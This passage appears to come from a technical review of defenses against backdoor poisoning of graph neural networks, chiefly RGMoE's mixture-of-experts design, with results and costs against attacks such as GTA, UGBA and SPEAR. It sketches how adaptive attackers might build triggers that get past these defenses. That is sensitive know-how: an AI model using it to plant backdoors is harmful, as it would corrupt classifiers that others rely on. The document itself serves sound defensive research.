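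The other effective approach was adding strong random noise to the trigger features, so that the nodes no longer predict one another. This required large triggers or many poisoned nodes, and the researchers tried triggers of up to 100 nodes. Some of these attacks barely affected clean accuracy, so a defender who checks only accuracy would miss them. A simple search for nodes with many new neighbors might work better.

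### RGMoE: choosing between many networks

RGMoE, a defense by Feng and colleagues, relies less on finding poisoned data. It trains up to 48 small GNNs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each node. The idea is that some experts will happen to base their predictions on neighbors other than the trigger.

Some experts in a mixture-of-experts model can resist backdoors even without special training. In an ordinary mixture of 48 experts on OGB-arxiv, the UGBA attack succeeded less than 20% of the time against about a fifth of the experts. But the router sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to those experts.

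RGMoE therefore changes both parts. To make the experts more diverse, it estimates how much each of a node's neighbors contributes to each expert's output, and training penalizes pairs of experts whose estimates are too similar. If one expert relies heavily on the trigger, this penalty pushes the others to rely on different neighbors.

The router then learns from disagreement:

1. For each node, measure how far the experts' predictions are from their average.
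2. Flag nodes whose disagreement is more than one standard deviation above the mean.
3. Replace the training label of each flagged node with the experts' average prediction, optionally reducing the share of the original predicted class.
4. Retrain the router on these soft labels and on the ordinary labels of the other nodes.

Suppose 38 of 48 experts confidently label a poisoned biology paper "physics" and the other ten say "biology". Their average, 79% physics, would still teach the router to favor the attacker's label. If the defender multiplies the physics share by 0.2 and rescales, the soft label becomes 43% physics and 57% biology. The optional reduction can therefore determine which label the router learns to favor when most experts respond to the trigger.

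Wrongly flagging a clean node does less harm here than in unlearning, because the router still learns from the experts' average prediction instead of being penalized for predicting the correct label. But reducing the top class can hurt clean nodes on which the experts disagree for ordinary reasons, for example because a paper spans two fields.

### RGMoE's results and costs

RGMoE lowered the average success rate of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to 0.8%. The highest rate was 3.2%, for GTA on OGB-arxiv. RGMoE needs many experts, since attack success was above 25% on three of the four datasets with 12 experts and close to zero with 48. Only a sixth of the experts run for each prediction, which takes much less computation than running all 48.

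Feng and colleagues report that clean accuracy is often slightly higher than with an ordinary GNN trained on the poisoned data. The results are less favorable when compared with the same mixture of experts without the two defensive parts. Under GTA, those parts lowered clean accuracy from 49.4% to 42.1% on Flickr and from 61.2% to 57.5% on OGB-arxiv. Under DPGBA, they raised it slightly on three datasets and lowered it by about 3 percentage points on Cora. The extra experts therefore seem to improve accuracy, and the defensive parts sometimes offset that gain.

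RGMoE also defends against attacks meant only to lower accuracy. After an attacker changed 10% of the edges in OGB-arxiv, an ordinary GNN was 34.5% accurate and RGMoE 39.9%, compared with 64.5% for a GNN on the clean graph. RGMoE protected better against injected nodes, raising accuracy from 58.8% to 63.3%, about the same as without an attack. But on Cora, two simpler defenses, GNNGuard and SoftMedian, were at least 4 percentage points more accurate than RGMoE when the attacker changed 5% of the edges, and 1 to 2 points more at 10%.

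### Triggers and tasks that remain difficult

CoGBD and RGMoE were tested only against attacks designed without knowledge of them. An attacker who knows CoGBD could add its reconstruction error to the trigger generator's loss. An attacker who knows RGMoE could train a similar mixture of experts and search for triggers that fool nearly all of them. Neither attack is certain to work, but the near-zero success rates don't measure how well these defenses would resist them.

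PRAETORIAN and RGMoE were not tested against SPEAR, and both may have trouble with it. PRAETORIAN's external score measures changes in the neighbors' predictions, not in the prediction for the hidden node. Its internal score favors predictable nodes, whereas SPEAR makes a node less like its surroundings. RGMoE's experts rely on different neighbors, but a trigger in the node's own features can reach all of them.

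Chen and colleagues describe another kind of trigger for graphs with several types of nodes, such as authors and papers. The attacker picks an existing node and uses a connection to it as the trigger, adding only one edge per poisoned node and no new nodes. They report that mainstream graph backdoor defenses fail against this attack and that the same trigger works on ordinary graphs. CoGBD's edge-cutting step would help only if the chosen node had an unusually large reconstruction error, which an ordinary, well-connected node might not have.

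All three defenses are for node classification. Yang and colleagues suggest that PRAETORIAN could be adapted to graph classification by looking for predictable nodes inside each graph and measuring the influence of whole subgraphs, but they leave this to future work. Anti-backdoor learning might transfer better to graph classification. Each training graph is a separate example, like an image, so a trigger in one graph doesn't spread to others. In the basic subgraph attack, the relabeled graphs also share little besides the trigger, so a network should learn the poison first.
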